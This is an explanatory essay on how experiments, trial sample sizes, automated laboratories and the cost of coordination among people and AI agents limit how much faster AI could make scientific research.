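Even a system that learned as efficiently as a person would have to wait for facts that nobody knows yet. In biology, medicine and much of engineering, those facts come from experiments on living things and materials. AI companies can improve their software without such experiments, but they would need experiments to cure a disease or develop a new way of making chips.

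### What thinking can shorten

Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug keeps old mice strong. The times in the table are hypothetical.

| Step | Weeks now | Weeks if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the literature and choose a drug | 6 | 0 |
| Design the experiment | 2 | 0 |
| Get approval for work on animals | 6 | 6 |
| Breed the mice | 20 | 20 |
| Let them age on the drug | 52 | 52 |
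| Test their strength and examine tissue | 6 | 6 |
| Analyse the results | 4 | 0 |
| Write the paper | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

Instantaneous thinking would make this project only about 1.2 times as fast.

Better thinking helps more when it changes the experiment. Suppose an AI system finds a blood test that predicts after 12 weeks how strong the mice will be after 52. The project then takes 44 weeks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei guesses that reliable markers of this kind may be the most important thing needed for drugs against human ageing, which takes decades. But to show that a marker predicts the outcome they care about, researchers first need results from subjects that have aged.

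### Why small effects need large trials

Thinking can't remove noise either. Suppose a pill lowers blood pressure by 0.1 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much blood pressure differs between people. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the pill lowers blood pressure by 1.5 points. Researchers give $n$ people the pill and $n$ people a dummy pill, then compare the two averages. Because people differ, the gap between the averages varies by chance. The standard deviation of this gap, called the standard error, is $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the standard deviation between people.

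Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none, which means that the gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also want *power* of 80%, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For that, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. If $d$ is the effect in standard deviations, then $d = 2.80\sqrt{2/n}$, and so

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

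When $d$ is 0.1, the trial needs about 1,570 people in each group. A cleverer analyst can't reduce that number with the same measurements. If blood pressure follows a bell curve, no other test that treats rises and falls alike is more likely to detect the effect. With 100 people per group, even a superintelligence using the same standards of proof would detect the effect only 11% of the time.

The number falls if researchers change the trial itself. In the table, readings from the same person at different times have a correlation of 0.7.

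| Change to the trial | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| None | 3,140 |
| Take account of each person's blood pressure before the trial | 1,600 |
| Remove measuring errors that cause half of the variation | 1,570 |
| Test a pill with twice the effect | 785 |
| Give everyone the pill and the dummy pill in turn | 470 |
| Test a pill with five times the effect | 126 |

The minimum amount of data a trial needs can be reduced, but not by analysis alone. Researchers have to build a better instrument, measure patients before treatment or find a more effective pill. Giving every patient both of the pills being compared works only for treatments whose effects wear off, which rules out surgery and most cures.

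Finding treatments with larger effects does the most to reduce the size of trials, because doubling the effect cuts the number of people needed by a factor of four. Amodei argues that small effects are much of the reason clinical trials are slow. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether the drug is worth taking. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

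Researchers can also reduce the number of participants they need by choosing hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Suppose each test needs 3,140 people and one in 20 of the pills works. With 80% power, researchers need 78,500 people for each real effect they find, and more than half of the effects they announce will be false alarms. If half of the pills work, they need only 7,850 people, and about 6% of the announced effects are false. In this example, choosing better hypotheses makes the trials ten times as productive, but each trial still needs as many people and takes as long.

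### Can thinking replace the experiment?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think experiments will hold AI back less than people expect. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, they accept that even a very fast-thinking AI must sometimes wait for results. But they argue that it could find the answer in old observations, find a quicker test, or run many unreliable tests in parallel. It could also build something that works whichever theory is right, as engineers did with GPS satellites, which could keep time with or without Einstein's corrections.

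They also suggest running many tests at once and separating their effects afterwards. In the blood pressure trial, researchers could test ten pills on the same 3,140 people, instead of 31,400, by tossing a coin for each person and each pill to decide whether that person takes it. The pills must not interfere with one another, though, and each person would be taking about five experimental drugs.

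Engineers already think more when tests cost more. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers try things constantly and fix what breaks, while people who build space probes work hard to get everything right before launch. This is good evidence that thought can replace some tests. But probe engineers can use the laws of motion to predict a flight very precisely, and nobody has equations that predict a liver's behavior that well.

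Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. If "most" means just over half, they worked more than five times as fast in those two years as in the previous 11. So clever people did remove a bottleneck, but it took them most of the project, and the new equipment had to be built first.

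Their main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They write that scientists waited eight years to test it on new data, using photographs of stars near the Sun taken during the 1919 eclipse. Careful thinkers did not need to wait, because the theory already explained why the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

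A theory that explains an old puzzle without being adjusted to fit it deserves belief before anyone runs a new test. But the puzzle of Mercury's orbit came from generations of careful observation. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier identified it in 1859 and attributed it to an unseen planet. That was a sensible guess, since he had explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus the same way, and astronomers had then found Neptune. Others proposed dust near the Sun, or a force of gravity that weakens slightly faster with distance than Newton thought. With suitable numbers, each idea could fit Mercury's orbit, so astronomers had to look for the planet to find out that it wasn't there.

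The figure of eight years is also misleading. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein published a prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight, but it was half the correct value. He finished the theory that gives the full value in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. He corrected the prediction by thinking, without data from an eclipse, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But one of history's best physicists had reasoned carefully and still had the wrong prediction for four years.

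Yudkowsky had made a bolder claim in an earlier short story, "That Alien Message". In the story, a smarter humanity receives pictures from another universe, one every ten years, and works out much of its physics from the first few. Yudkowsky's point is that people extract very little from what they see. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, titotal quotes this passage and tries to rebut it.

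At best, each bit of data halves the number of possible theories, so 40 well-chosen bits could pick one theory out of a trillion. A single webcam frame has millions of bits, but they help only if they bear on the question. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes the motion of a falling apple by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre in a fall of one metre. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that change is about a millionth of a pixel, which is too small for the camera to detect.

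The frames therefore fit both theories, so choosing between them requires some other criterion, such as simplicity. In the online discussion of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, one participant argues that Newton's theory is easily the simpler one, since it takes far fewer symbols to write down and doesn't require curved spacetime. Another view is that quantum theory more or less forces weak gravity to look like general relativity. If so, a system that knew quantum theory might reach Einstein's equations quickly. But people learned quantum theory from experiments on light and atoms, and the frames of the apple don't contain that data.

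Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be among the hypotheses. That is plausible, but scientists also have to find out which hypothesis is true. Amodei observes that particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Biology is probably harder to work out by pure deduction than physics. A few equations describe gravity everywhere, while much of how a cell works is an accident of evolution that researchers have to learn by studying cells.

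### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, proposes asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limits, some of which could loosen over time because intelligent systems can work on reducing them.

| What limits the gains from intelligence | Amodei's example | A possible way round it |
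|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Learn from cells what used to require animals |
| Need for data | Particle physics | Build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another | Little; even powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system |
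| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei therefore predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He is open to an even larger gain over that period, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year. Some experiments have to build on the results of earlier ones, and each takes a minimum amount of time. If developing a drug takes a year from start to finish, which Amodei considers feasible, ten years allow ten rounds of learning from patients, while a single year allows only one, even if companies test a thousand drugs in parallel.

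To support the tenfold figure, Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

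CRISPR is a weaker example than it seems of a discovery that smarter researchers could have made much sooner. In the 1980s, biologists saw only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. In 2005, they recognised pieces of viruses in the pattern, with the help of genome databases that did not exist when they first saw it. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that it protects bacteria. Smarter researchers would surely have saved some of the 25 years the work took, but some of that time went into collecting the facts that made the idea possible.

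Others think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. The question is reasonable for laboratory methods, where people have often found shortcuts. A shortcut is harder to see for learning a drug's effects on people after 20 years, unless some earlier sign predicts them.

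### More ideas than anyone can test

Some scientists who use AI already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Among those who reported a net time saving, AI saved an average of nearly seven hours a week (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026).

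DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that scientists in many fields spend nearly eight hours a week on physical experiments and data collection, and put only about a fifth of the time AI saves them into this work. A scientist who saves seven hours would therefore gain 1.4 hours for experiments, an increase of about 18%, while AI can multiply the number of ideas many times over. When asked what limits their research most, 24% of all survey respondents chose physical experiments and data collection, as did 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

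These answers may overrepresent keen users of AI because Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A backlog can also grow without science slowing down, and more than 80% of the scientists thought that their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years. A longer list of ideas is also useful if it contains better ones and someone can pick them out.

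Codreanu told the newsletter writer Annelies Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the survey did not examine the quality of the ideas, but that many seem worth considering. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank them. Choosing the criteria is the hard part, because an easy test of a minor idea has to be weighed against an expensive test of an important one.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with these experts. A small model trained on the experts' ratings did up to 27% better than the best existing models, and agreed with the experts about as well as human peer reviewers do. So AI can learn scientists' taste from examples. But these ratings are opinions, and the scientists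 favoured ideas that resembled their own. A model that copies their taste may also copy their mistakes, which only experiments would reveal.

Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In computer science they can do this by reviewing code, but checking a model's prediction of what a new protein does takes an experiment, because someone has to make the protein and test it.

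Records of what scientists do with AI fit their answers. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examines 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which include most physical work. In the report's scenarios, statistics and computer science could roughly double their output with today's AI, and increase it up to 15 or 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical.

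By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold gain means about 6% of the work still takes as long as before. If half the work in a laboratory science is physical, automating the other half would only double output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) likewise reports that laboratory work limits the estimated gains in biology and chemistry.

### Automated laboratories

Robots could run many of the waiting tests. DeepTech深科技 reports that in July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million to build the DREAM Cloud Lab. Researchers will describe what they want a protein to do, AI will design candidates, and machines will make and test them and send the results back to the AI. The plan is to cover more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day, at about $67 each if the grant pays all the costs.

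This is fast for a laboratory, but the number of proteins tested is tiny compared with the number possible. A medium-sized protein is a chain of about 300 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 kinds. There are 16 million ways to change two of them, so the laboratory could spend the four years on a single protein and test less than 2% of these variants. The AI's choice of which proteins to make will therefore matter as much as the speed of the robots.

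Robots also increase the number of tests more than the number of rounds, because adding machines makes the batches larger but doesn't make the cells that produce the proteins grow faster. If making and testing a batch takes a week, an AI can test 300,000 proteins over four years in about 200 rounds of 1,500. If it takes a year, the AI can test the same number but has only four chances to learn from its mistakes.

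Most experiments are harder to automate than these. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. AI companies are investing anyway. According to DeepTech深科技, Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had set up its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, after earlier trials in which Claude worked with robotic arms and liquid-handling machines.

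The data from automated laboratories may be worth more than the individual results. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the best example of computing replacing experiments, because it does in seconds what used to take a doctoral student years. But Duraisamy estimates that the data it learned from took about 100,000 years of doctoral students' work to produce. AlphaFold also solved one well-defined problem, predicting a fixed shape from a protein's sequence, and biologists want to know much more about proteins. An automated laboratory could gather data for the next such problem much faster than students did, if robots can do the experiments.

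### Two decades of self-driving cars

Some experiments are slow because they could hurt people. This is why self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Better software let companies test in more realistic conditions, which gave them better data for improving the software further, but safety limited how much they could expand testing in each round.

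Some faults also appear only in real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another, disturbing people in nearby apartments. A simulation will include a problem like that only if somebody thinks of it first.

Proving that a car is safe also takes a minimum number of miles. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. If self-driving cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of their covering $m$ hundred million miles without a death would be $e^{-1.2m}$, which drops below 5% at $m = 2.5$. A company would therefore need 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars are safer than average, or about 400 million with one death. Waymo's 200 million miles would not be enough even without a death. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can learn from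 them sooner, much as the mouse researchers could use a blood test.

The two decades spent developing self-driving cars do not show how long a more capable AI system would take. Part of that time was spent waiting for better learning methods, since the deep learning boom began only in 2012. A system that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager would need far less practice. But people would still want evidence that it rarely kills anyone, and collecting that evidence would take just as many miles however quickly the system learned.

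Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy. They argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. This limit depends on what people will accept, so it could change if people trusted AI more or if the need were urgent, as it was for COVID vaccines.

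### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematicians don't have to wait for physical experiments. In 2025, Duraisamy guessed that AI could take over about 90% of what slows mathematics down but only 30% of what slows aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. If so, AI could make mathematics at most 10 times faster and aviation at most 1.4 times faster. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, similarly contrasts mathematics with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

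In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their combined running time was about 880,000 hours, or 100 years. They could finish so quickly because they worked in parallel and could test their reasoning entirely on computers.

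If the same agents had spent 88 hours on a new cancer drug, they might have produced an excellent list of candidates, but many cell cultures take longer than that to grow. The proof suggests that AI could soon do the thinking in empirical research very quickly. The mouse experiment would then take 84 weeks instead of 100, and the researchers might also gain from a better choice of drug or a better design.

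The theorem also applies only to the equations. Real water is made of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing it before the speed in them becomes infinite. Finding where they fail requires measurements. Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, the chaotic motion these equations are supposed to describe, says that in parts of the field it is unclear even what would count as progress. In those parts, 10,000 agents would have no agreed goal to check their work against.

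Even in mathematics, people can become the slow step. DeepTech深科技 reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has warned of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than people can understand and review them and fit them into the rest of the subject. The backlog delays human understanding more than it delays the AI, which can build on a computer-checked theorem immediately.

AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine, because its experiments need no ethics committee and don't have to wait for anything to grow. Researchers can also give two models the same million test questions, which removes much of the noise, as if every patient in a drug trial could take both drugs. But they can't verify a new training method by checking each step of an argument, as they would with a proof. They have to train a model with it and see what happens. Codreanu told Gamble that fields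 which can do all their testing on computers still depend on access to computing power, the cost of large simulations, and good data.

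## How knowledge moves through research groups and companies

People's own limits slow human research, as do waits for computer chips and lab mice. People need years of education before they can contribute to a field, they spend time keeping one another informed, and they know a lot that they have never written down. If AI researchers avoid these human limits, they could overtake people even in fields where experiments get no faster.

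### Longer training and narrower fields

Each generation of researchers must learn more than the previous one to reach the frontier of its field. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that researchers respond by studying longer, or by specializing more narrowly and working with people who know the rest. He found signs of both in American patent records. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, inventors became less likely to switch fields, and the number of inventors per patent grew by about 17% per decade.

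Advances also take more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists found that it took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each researcher's contribution therefore halved about every ten years.

AI could reverse this decline only to the extent that human limits caused it. Longer training explains very little of it. If the age at which inventors start rose by 0.6 years per decade, they would have started about two and a half years later in 2014 than in 1971. If a career used to last 40 years, the industry would need only about 7% more inventors to make up for the lost time.

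The rest of the 18-fold increase could come from researchers' narrower knowledge and larger teams, from rival companies solving the same problems, or from the physics of very small transistors. Some of it may reflect spending on equipment, because Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by skilled workers' pay. AI researchers who knew every speciality might need smaller teams, but the physics would be just as hard. Estimates of diminishing returns in AI research are also based on the work of human researchers, so they may understate what AI researchers would achieve with the same effort.

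### The cost of working together

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Someone has to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950.

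Suppose that every pair has to talk for half an hour a week, and that everyone works 40 hours.

| People in the group | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 190 | 780 | 1,770 | 3,240 |
| Hours each person spends talking | 4.5 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 29.5 | 40 |
| Hours left for other work, whole group | 355 | 610 | 820 | 630 | 0 |

This group gets the most done with about 40 people, who spend half their time talking. Real organisations grow much larger because most of their members never talk to each other. If 100 people work in ten groups of ten, and only the ten group leaders talk across groups, the number of pairs who talk drops from 4,950 to 495. But anything one group learns then has to pass through two leaders to reach another group.

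Thinking faster avoids this problem because it adds no new pairs of people. Cotra says the tenfold uplift that Anthropic's researchers may be getting from AI is more like letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside than like giving each one a team of ten, which never gets ten times as much done. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research as much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

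### What a head office doesn't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot know these facts, but a central planner could hardly collect them all before they changed. Hayek argued that prices solve much of this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why.

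Inside a company, people have to pass on such facts themselves. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, argued in *The Limits of Organization* (1974) that the channels they use have limited capacity, because people can take in only so much. Organisations get more through these channels by developing a code, such as forms, abbreviations and shared habits, that lets people say a lot in a few words. But newcomers take a long time to learn the code, and it works badly for unexpected news.

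Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why companies have several levels. Suppose 100 workers each meet ten problems a day, and one problem in ten is hard. Teaching all 100 to solve the hard ones would be expensive. If they pass the hard ones on, the company only has to train five specialists who each solve 20 a day. The hierarchy reduces the training needed, but workers spend time asking for help.

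Some knowledge is hard to pass on. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to explain how. Such *tacit knowledge* matters in research too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded by following published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

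### Workers that a company can copy

A company that has trained one excellent AI engineer can run as many copies as it has chips for. Dwarkesh Patel explores the consequences in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. Because all the copies share the cost of training, the company could afford to give them the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and put the copies on a thousand projects.

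This would remove most of the burden that Benjamin Jones described, since every copy starts at the frontier. It also partly solves Polanyi's problem, because skills that a model can't put into words are still in its weights, so its copies have them too. But tacit knowledge that only people have must still get into the weights first.

Copying also weakens Garicano's reason for hierarchies, because a company has to pay only once to train a model that can solve hard problems. The company may still want a hierarchy, because more capable models cost more to run. If a large model costs 20 units per problem and a small one costs 1, giving all 1,000 problems to the large model costs 20,000 units. Having the small model try them all and pass on the 100 hard ones costs 3,000.

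In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried a similar division of labour, with a strong model choosing experiments for other agents to carry out. On one programming task, workers using a cheaper model scored slightly higher than workers using the strong model, at the same total cost of $100. On another task, the workers using the strong model did better.

A company can also copy an AI worker in the middle of a project, which it can't do with a person. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), researchers periodically copied an agent's working files into several parallel branches, gave each branch a fresh conversation, and continued from the branch that did best. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this consistently beat a single agent that worked straight through with the same total computing.

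### Pooling what the copies learn

Patel goes further and imagines a central AI modelled on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Its copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer, and the central AI absorbs whatever they learn. The copies exchange internal representations instead of words, so they rarely misunderstand each other. Patel was only 25% sure that automated firms would work roughly like this.

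Copying AI agents needs no new technology, but pooling their experience is harder. If each agent writes about 500,000 tokens a day, as in the test that Chan and colleagues used, 1,000 agents write 500 million. An agent that read all of this would read 1,000 times as much as it wrote. A million-token prompt holds only two agents' daily output, so Arrow's limit on channels applies to AI companies too.

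A company could instead train its next model on everything the agents wrote. Even a million agents would write only 500 billion tokens a day, and leading open models have trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. But today's models usually need many examples to learn something, so the new model might not pick up a lesson that one agent learned once. The other agents also couldn't benefit from the lesson until the new model was ready.

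Sharing more information can make today's agents perform worse. Zhang and colleagues had agents optimise a small program to run in as few processor cycles as possible. When each worker saw only its own assignment and results, the best programs from three runs averaged 1,112 cycles. When workers could read the full record and one another's current solutions, the best program took 1,336 cycles, though they tried this in only one full run.

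*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem caused by long memory. Four agents worked on a programming contest problem and could see one another's solutions. As their records grew, the agents thought less before each attempt, and their typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30. After their progress had slowed, they improved their score by 1.4% when they carried on with their full records, compared with 9.2% when they restarted from the same point with only the best solution so far. The restart cost a little more than half as much.

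Both experiments suggest that choosing what to pass on matters as much as being able to pass it on. A footnote in Patel's essay mentions the related possibility that automated firms will want their agents to keep communicating in discrete tokens after all, because compressing information forces the agents to work out what matters.

### Copies that have the same idea

Agents with the same weights tend to produce the same ideas. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, two agents added the same feature to the same program and got the same score. Their work overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI systems that search for information. Parallel searches began with nearly identical queries, found overlapping evidence and failed together.

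Statisticians have a formula for how much a group's answers are worth when its members tend to agree. If $N$ agents answer the same question and any two answers have correlation $\rho$, the group is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. However large the group gets, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$.

| Correlation between answers | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
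|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If AI researchers' opinions have a correlation of 0.1, even the 20 million that OpenAI could perhaps run would provide the equivalent of only ten independent opinions on any one question. This limit doesn't apply when they divide a job into parts, because then they are answering different questions.

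In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how varied the answers from groups of LLM agents are. The title refers to Max Ringelmann's 1913 finding that people pull less hard on a rope as their group gets larger. On hard multiple-choice questions, the answers of 30 agents that debated one another were no more varied than those of a single agent. On mathematical word problems, 30 agents that only rechecked their own answers gave the equivalent of about six different answers, while 30 that debated gave fewer than two.

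The agents tended to be wrong about the same questions, so their agreement didn't come only from knowing the right answers. Debate also added little beyond a second look at the question. On the word problems, agents improved about as much when the "other agents' answers" they read were answers to unrelated questions. Mixing different models was the only thing Bertalanič and Fortuna tried that raised the limit on variety. They tested mostly small open models, so the numbers may differ for frontier systems.

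Companies can reduce duplication in other ways that take little extra computing. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* had a model propose many opening queries and then picked the ones that differed most. This raised scores by five to seven points on questions that require combining several facts, with the same amount of computing. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the agent that assigned experiments used less than 0.6% of all tokens. When they removed its assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature, and progress slowed in every comparison.

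These methods keep agents from doing the same thing twice, but they don't help if the model never thinks of the right approach. People who studied at different universities and worked on different projects have different blind spots. A company that runs a million copies of its best model may have to use weaker models as well to get some of that variety.

### What happens as teams grow

Whether more agents help depends partly on what the experimenters hold fixed. If a team has to share the computing that a single agent would have used, every message between its members leaves less for the work. If only the deadline is fixed, a larger team uses more computing and counts as better if it finishes more work in that time.

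*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with computing held fixed. Teams of agents did up to 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis and up to 70% worse at a planning game based on Minecraft. Across all tasks and team structures, the average team did almost exactly as well as a single agent.

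The financial task divides naturally, since one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. In the game, making a wall takes three quick steps: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the recipe was quick to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its computing power to exchange messages about a job that one agent could have finished.

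Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns agents took grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, not far from the square implied by Brooks's count of pairs. By their formula, growing from five agents to ten would roughly triple the number of turns. Adding agents tended to worsen performance on tasks that one agent could already complete more than about 45% of the time. So teams may help less with a given task as models improve, but better models can also take on larger tasks, which are easier to divide.

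*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as a team grows from one agent to eight. This is weak evidence about today's systems, because the models date from 2024 and the tests were small. On abstract algebra, for example, one model's accuracy fell from 73% with four agents to 65% with eight, a difference of only four answers out of 51.

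In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) applied Brooks's ideas to agents that build web applications. As they added agents, the number of tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. But tokens per agent is a poor measure of productivity, because a few idle agents would also lower it. They also tested the "surgical team" that Brooks recommended, in which specialists support one person in charge. It produced work of competitive quality and used about as many tokens as other ways of organising agents, but took longer.

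Tan and colleagues split a fixed budget among four agents that worked separately. The agents' average score on the programming contest problem was 21% higher than a single agent's. Splitting the budget made no difference on a task much closer to AI research, improving the training of a small language model.

Larger teams can save a lot of time even when they don't produce better results. Zhang and colleagues gave their program-optimising system a billion tokens and varied the number of workers. One worker took 98 hours, seven took 18 and fifteen took 15, and the resulting programs were almost equally fast. Fifteen workers were 6.6 times as fast as one, which is the speedup expected under Amdahl's law if 9% of the work had to run in sequence. In that case, no number of workers could be more than about 11 times as fast as one.

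The largest of these experiments, *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), fixed only the time. Teams had six hours to rebuild complex software without seeing its code or using the internet. On average across five programs, one agent's version passed 19% of the tests and a 128-agent team's version passed 29%. For Pandoc, which converts documents between formats, the pass rate rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that.

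The 1,024 agents used about a thousand times as many agent-hours as the single agent, and Zhan and colleagues didn't test what one agent could do with more time. But a company in a hurry may accept using more agent-hours to get results sooner. On Pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while eight agents needed an hour and a half.

All the agents had the same instructions and no manager, but they organised themselves. In the team of 128, they chose reviewers with relevant experience and went back to the same ones later. In the team of 1,024, several agents specialised in combining other agents' work. They had started out identical, so they must have become specialists through what each had done and read. Even identical copies therefore come to know different things, which they have to pass on to each other.

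Several smaller or less detailed results fit this pattern of gains that shrink as teams grow:

- According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in groups, Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks. Scores kept rising, but by less and less.
- In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), six agents that planned routes for robots typically searched about twice as fast as one.
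- In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 raised the number of completed tasks for most models. But the agents struggled to keep up with one another's requests, and the efficiency score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

Most of these tasks have a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not test goals that are vague or slow to evaluate, and much of research has such goals. People still do some of the coordinating. According to *Avalon-M1*, OpenAI's researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another while the agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations.

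### Recording what people do at work

A copy of an AI system in the head office and a copy in a factory have the same weights, but only the one in the factory can hear that a pump has started to rattle. Someone or something therefore still has to observe the local facts that Hayek described, as well as the know-how that people have built up in their jobs.

In Forethought's essay, Davidson proposes having 1,000 people in each occupation record four months of their work, which would add up to over 300 years of experience per occupation. Screen recordings and head cameras could capture some of this knowledge because they would show how people do their work, not just the finished product.

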